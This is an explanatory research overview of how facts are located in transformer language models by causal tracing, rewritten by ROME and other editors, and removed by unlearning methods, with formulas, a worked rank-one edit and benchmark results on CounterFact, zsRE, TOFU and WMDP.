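# Locating, Editing and Unlearning Facts in Language Models: How Subnetwork Unlearning Compares with Causal Tracing and Model Editing

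## Facts in a transformer, and what it means to locate, edit or unlearn them

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. It also learns facts from the huge amounts of text it is trained on. For example, GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". That fact is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the 1.5 billion numbers that training adjusted. Researchers have tried to find where such facts are stored, and to change or remove them without damaging the rest.

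The best-known approach starts with causal tracing, which looks for the point in the computation where the model recalls a fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) then rewrites the fact with a small change to one weight matrix. Subnetwork unlearning instead searches for a sparse set of weights whose removal or retraining makes the model lose the chosen knowledge. Knowing where a fact is stored may not help anyone change or remove it, and much of the dispute is about what it means to locate or remove a fact.

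People want to remove or change facts in models for several reasons. Models can repeat personal details from their training text, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that privacy laws in the EU and California give people a right to have such data deleted. Models can also hold hazardous knowledge, and jailbreak prompts can get around their training to refuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a jailbroken model cannot supply knowledge it lacks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) also mentions outdated information, which needs to be replaced, whereas a home address needs to be removed. Retraining from scratch on cleaned data would meet all of these needs, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request.

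### How a prompt becomes an answer

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". Every token then gets a hidden state, a vector that at the start encodes only which token it is and where it stands. The layers add to that vector in turn. As Meng, Bau and colleagues write in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

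$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of attention, which gathers information from the hidden states of this token and the tokens before it. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token, "downtown", into a probability for every possible next token.

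In our prompt, the word "downtown" doesn't indicate which landmark is meant, so attention has to bring that information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at "le" cannot depend on later tokens, so if the model retrieves facts about the Space Needle there, it does so without using the later words that call for a city.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Each MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to read the pair as a memory. Leaving out bias terms, the layer computes

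$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top)\cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key: its product with the input $x$ is large when the input matches some pattern. The matching row $v_i$ of the second matrix is a value, which the layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to the match. One such pair corresponds to one neuron of the MLP layer. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

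To test this, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that most activated each one. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. A key in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface wording, such as a particular last word, while those in the higher layers matched topics.

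The claim about values has weaker support. If a value promotes the token that tends to follow its key's pattern, its top-ranked token should often be the one that came next in the key's strongest example. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance but still low. The memories also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. So the key-value view does not imply that each fact has its own neuron.

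Even so, researchers still use this view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it in a comparison with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into readable features.

### Locating, editing and unlearning

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). One can try to locate a fact in a model, edit it or unlearn it, and papers often conflate these three tasks.

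Locating a fact means identifying the part of the model responsible for it, without changing the model. The resulting claim can be about activations or weights. Activations, such as hidden states, exist only while the model processes a prompt and differ from prompt to prompt, whereas weights stay fixed across prompts. For example, "The hidden state at 'le' after layer 15 carries the answer" is a claim about activations, while "Without these weights the model loses the answer" is a claim about weights. Neither claim follows directly from the other, because the hidden state after layer 15 is a running sum of everything the fifteen layers added, and any of them might have supplied Seattle.

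Editing a fact means changing the model so that it gives a specified new answer, such as Paris, without changing other facts. The edit doesn't have to remove the old association, as long as the model gives the new answer.

Unlearning doesn't specify a new answer for the model to give, so Zhang and colleagues define its goal by comparison with another model. They split the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and the unlearned model should behave like one trained only on the retain set. A model can fall short of this through suppression, where it stops expressing a fact that its weights still hold, whereas erasure removes the fact from the weights. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, also distinguish unlearning from pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller, regardless of what knowledge is lost. Subnetwork unlearning can also delete weights, but it chooses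 them according to what knowledge their deletion removes.

### How researchers score an edit

Suppose the edit changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. Efficacy measures whether the model now answers "Paris" to the edited prompt, and paraphrase generalisation measures whether it does so when the prompt is reworded. Specificity measures whether its answers about other subjects stay the same, for instance whether it still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

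Two datasets supply most of the test cases. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a false new fact with paraphrases and with prompts about neighbouring subjects. The older zsRE comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which turned 120 relations from the Wikidata knowledge base into question templates, originally for extracting facts from text.

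Benchmarks use the same terms for different tests. On zsRE, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the model's most probable one. On CounterFact, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, so an edit from Seattle to Paris would pass with Paris at 2% and Seattle at 1%. The measures of specificity differ even more. The zsRE test uses one unrelated fact drawn from a vast pool and barely detects damage. Every editor that Meng and colleagues tried scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on it, against 24.2% for the unedited model. CounterFact detects damage better because it tests neighbouring subjects. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on the new statement, efficacy reached 100% and the paraphrase score 87.9%, but the neighbourhood score dropped from 78.1% to 40.4% because the model had also learned to give the new answer for subjects that nobody had edited.

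### Common unlearning objectives

Most unlearning methods continue training with a loss that has two parts. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general form as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for its answer, and $\lambda$ for the importance of the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the current model gives the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for its probability before unlearning.

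- Gradient ascent runs training backwards: it minimises $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ on the forget set and has no retain term. This loss has no lower limit, so the updates keep pushing after the answer has gone, and the model soon produces gibberish.
- Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta\right)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. This loss cannot go below zero, and its push weakens as an answer becomes less probable than it originally was.
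- SimNPO replaces the comparison with the original model by the answer's log-probability divided by its length, because Fan and colleagues found that NPO forgot short answers less well than long ones.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on hidden states: at a chosen layer it pushes the states that forget data produce away from their usual values, and holds those of retain data in place.

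Li and colleagues introduced RMU and also described a version called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT takes its direction from the difference between the hidden states for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a hazardous topic. It updates only three adjacent layers, so the change is local in the weights, but Li and colleagues said they limited the update this way because it saved memory and was enough.

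### How researchers score unlearning

A forget score measures how much of the forget set remains in the model, a retain score measures how much of the retain set it has kept, and tests of general ability check for wider damage. The forget score is harder to interpret because the right result is rarely zero, since even a model that was never trained on a fact will sometimes guess it.

TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. A model is fine-tuned on all of them and must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, no pretraining text mentions them, so fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on only the remaining authors (the retain set) gives the ideal model for comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still describes TOFU as widely used.

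For each question, the truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, after adjusting for length. The correct answer is reworded because a model may no longer reproduce the exact sentence it was trained on but still favour the correct answer. A statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the ideal one, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A value close to 1 means that the test found no difference, but it may have missed one, especially in the smallest task, which has only 40 questions. "Model utility" combines nine scores from the retain set, questions on real authors and questions on general world facts.

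Fan and colleagues report these results for Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, on the task of forgetting 5% of the authors. The last column shows how much the model's answers on the retain set overlap with the correct ones.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retain set only (ideal) | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
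| Gradient ascent | about 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | about 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO nearly matches the ideal on the two headline measures. But the last column shows that the model has lost close to half its overlap on authors it was supposed to keep. Model utility does not show this loss because it is a harmonic mean, which depends most on its lowest components, and those hardly moved.

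Averages can also mislead when the target is hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, another open model, and its accuracy on their multiple-choice biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the MMLU scores for virology and computer security dropped sharply, so the method had also removed harmless knowledge in related subjects.

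None of these scores can distinguish erasing a fact from suppressing it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the unlearned model's activations, and the probes recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. This is evidence against the shallowest kind of suppression. A relearning test is harder to pass. Researchers briefly train the unlearned model on part of the forget set and measure how much comes back. If facts that were not in the relearning data also return, the model must have retained them. When Fan and colleagues retrained on a fifth of the TOFU forget set, forget quality declined for both NPO and SimNPO, but more slowly for SimNPO.

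Shankar and colleagues use "true forgetting" only for a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, and none of the method families they survey achieves it. How much this matters depends on why the information is being removed. They judge suppression good enough for stopping a model from reciting a copyrighted book, but not for removing hazardous knowledge, because an attacker who has the weights can train the model to relearn it.

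## Causal tracing: finding where a fact is recalled

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so it computes 48 hidden states for every token of "The Space Needle is in downtown". Causal tracing, introduced in the same paper as ROME, is a way to find the ones that matter most to the answer "Seattle". Meng and colleagues damage the model's information about the subject, then restore one hidden state at a time and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" is recovered.

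### Three runs of the model

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researchers record every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The other words stay intact, so the model can still tell that the prompt asks for a city, but it has lost much of what identified the Space Needle.
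3. In the restored run, they start from the same noisy embeddings, but at one chosen token and layer they overwrite the hidden state with its value from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual from this mixture of damaged and repaired states.

They repeat the restored run for every combination of token and layer, and the whole procedure with ten samples of noise for each prompt.

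Write $\mathbb{P}[o]$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run and $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect (TE) is the probability that the noise removes, and the indirect effect (IE) of a hidden state is the probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

$$\mathrm{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\ \mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

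Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 50 percentage points. Restoring the state at "le", the last token of "Needle", after layer 15 raises the probability to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. Restoring the state at "is" after the same layer raises it only to 11%, an indirect effect of 1 point. The indirect effects of all the states need not add up to the total effect, because restoring different states can bring back much the same information. For example, the state at "le" after layer 16 contains most of what was there after layer 15.

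### Results in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoration worked well at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result was expected, since the model reads its answer from there, but the second was new. The average indirect effect at the subject's last token peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 (counting from 0), nearly half of the total effect. The paper's appendix gives 15.0% as the average restored probability at that peak, which would make the effect about 6.5 points rather than 8.7. When the researchers instead picked the best layer at that token separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged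 19.5%, so the best layer must differ from fact to fact.

They also restored the outputs of attention and MLP layers separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and only 1.6 for attention. These figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers together, because restoring the output of a single layer had almost no effect. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

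They then ran a control to test how much the effect of restoring a state depends on later MLP layers. Restoring an early hidden state at "le" also changes the input to every later MLP layer at that token, and plain tracing measures only the combined effect of everything that happens after the restoration. So they froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run and traced again. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. This suggests that restoring a low-layer state helps mainly because middle MLP layers then process it, and that this processing is already complete in the higher layers.

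Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localised factual association hypothesis. In this hypothesis, the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token take in a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of that subject to the hidden state, and attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, and tested this by rewriting the weights of a single layer.

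### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves between tokens in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. They stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a range of layers. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So information about the relation ("is in downtown") reaches the last token first, followed by information about the subject.

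Geva and colleagues also examined the hidden state at the subject's last token by converting it into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of such tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When they set the outputs of early MLP layers to zero, ten at a time, that share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. This supports the claim that MLP layers supply the subject's properties, but suggests that they start doing so earlier in the network than the hypothesis says.

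The hypothesis fits less well with what attention does next, which is to select the answer from many properties rather than only copy it. If attention only copied the answer, "Seattle" should already stand out in the subject's hidden state, but the right answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average in the cases where an attention layer then made it the top token of its output. At least one attention layer did this at the last token for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In 30.2% of these attention cases in GPT-2 XL, an attention head (one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) also held the pairing of subject and answer in its own weights, so some factual associations seem to be stored there as well. These results rely on translating intermediate states into words, which Geva and colleagues call an approximation, especially in early layers.

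### What the measurement depends on

Causal tracing ranks activations and does not identify individual weights. The control with frozen outputs narrows the search to MLP layers at one token, but each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has about 20 million weights. Restoring a state also tests only whether it is enough to bring the answer back, not whether the model needs it. People still use traces to choose which weights to change. For example, *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to select the MLP layers that its unlearning method updates. This assumes that the layers most involved in recalling a fact are also the right ones to change, which later experiments have put in doubt.

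The result also depends on how one damages the subject. Meng and colleagues found that weak noise, at one standard deviation instead of three, made the total effect too small for useful tracing. Other kinds of strong noise gave smaller effects in the same places. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. They tested both methods on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

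Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, so that restoration partly measures how a malfunctioning model recovers. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small must identify which of two people received something. Certain attention heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave the two names similar shares (26% and 21%), but with swapped names they behaved normally. This only suggests that noise has a similar effect in factual recall, and Zhang and Nanda do not call the results with noise illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced the sharper peak.

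The measured importance of the subject's last token depends partly on the metric. Zhang and Nanda compared probabilities with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the summed effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times that at the middle subject tokens in terms of probability, but only 0.77 times in terms of the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the last token had the larger effect on both metrics, but the ratio fell from 4.33 for probability to 1.22 for the logit gap.

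Restoring several layers together also makes the peak look sharper. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, then compared the summed effects of neighbouring layers with the effect of restoring those layers together. For blocks of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring a block may keep out more of the damaged information. In either case, a peak of 6.6 points for ten layers measures the effect of the whole block and is weak evidence about the layer at its centre.

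### Other models and other kinds of answer

Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers played a larger part there. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced facts in 17 models. Most GPT and LLaMA models fitted the MLP account, but models based on Alibaba's Qwen were a clearer exception, since restoring their early attention layers at the last subject token had a large effect.

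Choe and colleagues' follow-up tests on Qwen gave conflicting results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, holding the most important attention layers in their corrupted state reduced the indirect effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layers. Yet when they set the outputs of early attention layers to zero, the model produced far fewer words related to the subject. They suggest that information can bypass a damaged attention layer.

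*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found a smaller role for attention in Qwen2.5-7B, where the main site was the usual MLP one at the last subject token and early attention was secondary. The same MLP site appeared in LLaMA-3-8B and in two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in a text instead of predicting the next word. Restoration recovered much less of the lost probability in the diffusion models, so recall there seems to be more spread out. Park and Jo also located recall in the diffusion models with a gradient-based method and by setting MLP outputs to zero. Both methods ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing did.

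Averages over many facts can also mix different ways of reaching an answer. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built separate test sets for each case. Causal tracing again pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model for exact recall, but to late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt for guesses and rules of thumb. Meng and colleagues selected facts by whether the model completed them correctly, which does not separate these cases.

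### The same fact in different words

Individual traces vary much more than the averages suggest. Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token was the first word of the name, not the last, for both "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi Electric".

The layer can also change when only the wording does. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper from July 2026 about a tool for exploring model edits, traced two facts in GPT-2 XL under three phrasings each:

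| Prompt | Answer | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

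The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the clean hidden states for those words are identical, whatever follows them. The move from layer 16 to layer 20 must therefore come from how the model uses those states later, unless the random noise accounts for it. The weights are also the same, so the fact cannot be stored in a different place.

Six prompts about two landmarks are very little evidence. Benz and colleagues report similar variation for other facts, which they do not list, and say firm conclusions would need a thorough study. They also note that the results tended to fall in the same region of the model, which is compatible with the averages over 1,000 facts, but they question using a trace to single out one layer.

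For some knowledge, even the region may vary between prompts. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied causal tracing to prompts about the current date and found no layer or token position that was consistently important across four types of prompt. Models may well recall the current year differently from a fact about a landmark, since there is no named subject like "Space Needle" from which to look up the answer.

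## ROME: rewriting one fact with a rank-one change

Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, but it measured only activations, so Meng and colleagues used ROME to test whether the weights of those layers store facts. It would support their hypothesis if changing one matrix made the model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, however the question was worded, without altering its answers about Seattle's other landmarks. They made the change at layer 18, the centre of the MLP effect in their traces.

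### The output matrix as a memory

ROME changes the second of the MLP layer's two matrices, here called $W$, and treats it as a linear memory. A key $k$ is the full list of neuron activations at one token, and its value is the vector $Wk$ that the layer adds to the hidden state. (In the earlier reading by Geva and colleagues, every single neuron had a key and a value of its own.)

Suppose the layer stores many such pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. One matrix usually can't reproduce all the pairs exactly, so the best $W$ is the one that minimises the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. To insert a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, ROME solves the same problem with one added condition:

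$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the stored keys, and it measures how strongly neurons fire across those keys, both individually and together. The column vector $\Lambda$ points from the old value for $k_*$ to the new one.

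Because $W$ is the best fit to the old pairs, $WC = VK^\top$. Adding the condition with a Lagrange multiplier gives $\hat{W}C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. Substituting this into $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ gives $\Lambda$. The old values $V$ cancel out, so one can edit the memory without knowing the values it stores, as long as one can estimate $C$. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They had to assume that $W$ was already the best fit to its keys, although nobody had trained it on a list of keys and values.

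The change to $W$ is a column times a row, which is what "rank one" means. It therefore moves every output in the same direction, and only the amount depends on the key:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for $k_*$ itself and can also be large for a subject with a similar key. An edit to the Space Needle is therefore most likely to affect other subjects that the model represents similarly, such as the neighbouring subjects in CounterFact.

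### A worked example

Take a memory with two neurons and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

We get this $C$ if the stored data contain the key $(1, 0)$ four times and the key $(0, 1)$ once. Before the edit, $W$ returns every key unchanged, so it maps $k_*$ to $(1, 1)$. The edited matrix must map $k_*$ to $(0, 2)$ instead.

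1. Dividing each entry of $k_*$ by the matching diagonal entry of $C$ gives $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\ 1)$.
2. The product of this vector with $k_*$ is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$.
3. The required change in output is $v_* - Wk_* = (-1,\ 1)$, so $\Lambda = (-1,\ 1)/1.25 = (-0.8,\ 0.8)$.
4. Multiplying the column $\Lambda$ by the row $(0.25,\ 1)$ gives the update, and adding it to $W$ gives the new matrix:

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

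The new matrix sends $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$, as required. It sends the common key $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.2)$ and the rare key $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.8, 1.8)$, so it moves the rare key's output four times as far as the common key's.

ROME changes the common key's output less because an error on that key counts four times in the total. The edit has to change the output for $k_*$ by $(-1, 1)$, and since $k_*$ is the sum of the two keys, the changes to their outputs must add up to that amount. An equal split would change each output by $(-0.5, 0.5)$, with a total squared error of $4 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5$. ROME's split gives $4 \times 0.08 + 1.28 = 1.6$. In a real model, $C$ likewise steers the change away from activation patterns that are common in ordinary text.

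### Choosing the key and the value

The formula leaves open which $k_*$ stands for the Space Needle and which $v_*$ stands for being in Paris. For the key, Meng and colleagues read the neuron activations in layer 18 at "le", the last token of the subject. These depend somewhat on the words that come before the name, so they put short random texts $x_j$, written by the model itself, in front of the subject $s$ and averaged the results:

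$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The paper's main text specifies 50 such prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix describes 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Leaving out the prefixes lowered the overall CounterFact score (the harmonic mean of the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores) from 89.2 to 86.1. Using more or longer prefixes made almost no difference.

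The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "in Paris". ROME finds one by gradient descent. It keeps all the weights fixed, replaces the MLP output at "le" with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ for up to 20 steps to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{P}_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,\mathbb{P}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

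Here $\mathbb{P}_z$ is the model's output with $z$ in place, $p$ is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", $o^*$ is "Paris", and $\lambda$ is a weight. The logarithm term favours a $z$ that makes "Paris" probable after every prefix. The other term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, to compare the model's continuations of the prompt $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", with those of the unedited model. It penalises a $z$ that would make the model describe the Space Needle as something other than a tower.

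Meng and colleagues call that failure essence drift. It can happen because the key at "le" is much the same whatever the prompt asks, so the new value also replaces anything else the layer used to add about the Space Needle. The penalty reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model sometimes still described *Sonic Drift 2* as a game, but once described it as a standard for Microsoft Office.

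### Editors that learn to edit

The main alternatives to ROME in 2022 were fine-tuning and two methods that train a separate network to make edits. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) introduced KE (KnowledgeEditor), a network that takes a question with its old and new answers and predicts a change to the model's weights. Its training penalises changes to the model's other predictions. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which passes the gradient that fine-tuning would use through small trained networks that turn it into a more targeted edit. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is itself a column vector times a row vector. MEND only has to transform those two vectors, so its networks stay small enough to edit models with more than 10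 billion parameters.

Neither method requires locating the fact first. De Cao and colleagues let KE change any part of the model and found that its updates were concentrated in a few components, although nothing in the training encouraged this. The largest gradients were in other components, so two plausible ways of identifying which weights matter for a fact already gave different results.

### Results on GPT-2 XL

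Meng and colleagues tested the editors on 10,000 zsRE records and 7,500 CounterFact records, making one edit at a time. They ran KE and MEND as supplied and again after retraining them on examples from the benchmark being tested. All figures are percentages from the 2022 paper.

| Editor | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase | zsRE specificity | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact neighbourhood |
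|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small changes only | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| KE | 65.5 | 61.4 | 24.9 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| KE, retrained | 92.4 | 90.0 | 23.8 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 |
| MEND | 75.9 | 65.3 | 24.1 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, retrained | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
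| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

On zsRE, ROME did well, but retrained MEND handled paraphrases better. The methods differed much more clearly on CounterFact, where ROME was the only editor that carried the new answer over to paraphrases and also left the answers for most neighbouring subjects unchanged. Retraining KE and MEND on CounterFact improved their paraphrase scores but made them give the new answer for almost every neighbour. One likely reason, at least for MEND, is that its training checks for damage on randomly chosen inputs, which are rarely about similar subjects. ROME also worked on the larger GPT-J, with a paraphrase score of 99.1% and a neighbourhood score of 78.9%.

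After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the ROME-edited model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, combining the new location with information it already stored about Scotland. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model described him as a physician and still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The model edited with MEND instead described Millikan as an immunologist. Fifteen volunteers also compared ROME's text with that of the fine-tuned model limited to small changes. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but tended to find it less fluent.

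These results support the hypothesis about middle MLP layers, and so does a test in which Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and paraphrase scores peaked around layer 18. But the best layer also seems to depend on the editing method. When Meng and colleagues used 50 facts to search for the best single layer to fine-tune, they chose layer 1, or layer 0 if they limited the size of the change, both far below the layers that causal tracing identified.

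### The old answer after an edit

ROME writes a new value for the subject's key, but a high efficacy score does not show that the old association is gone. After a ROME edit, the new answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one. In the tracing experiments, the correct answers had an average probability of only 27.0%. The inserted answer is therefore far stronger than most facts the model learned in training, and it may mask the old association without erasing it.

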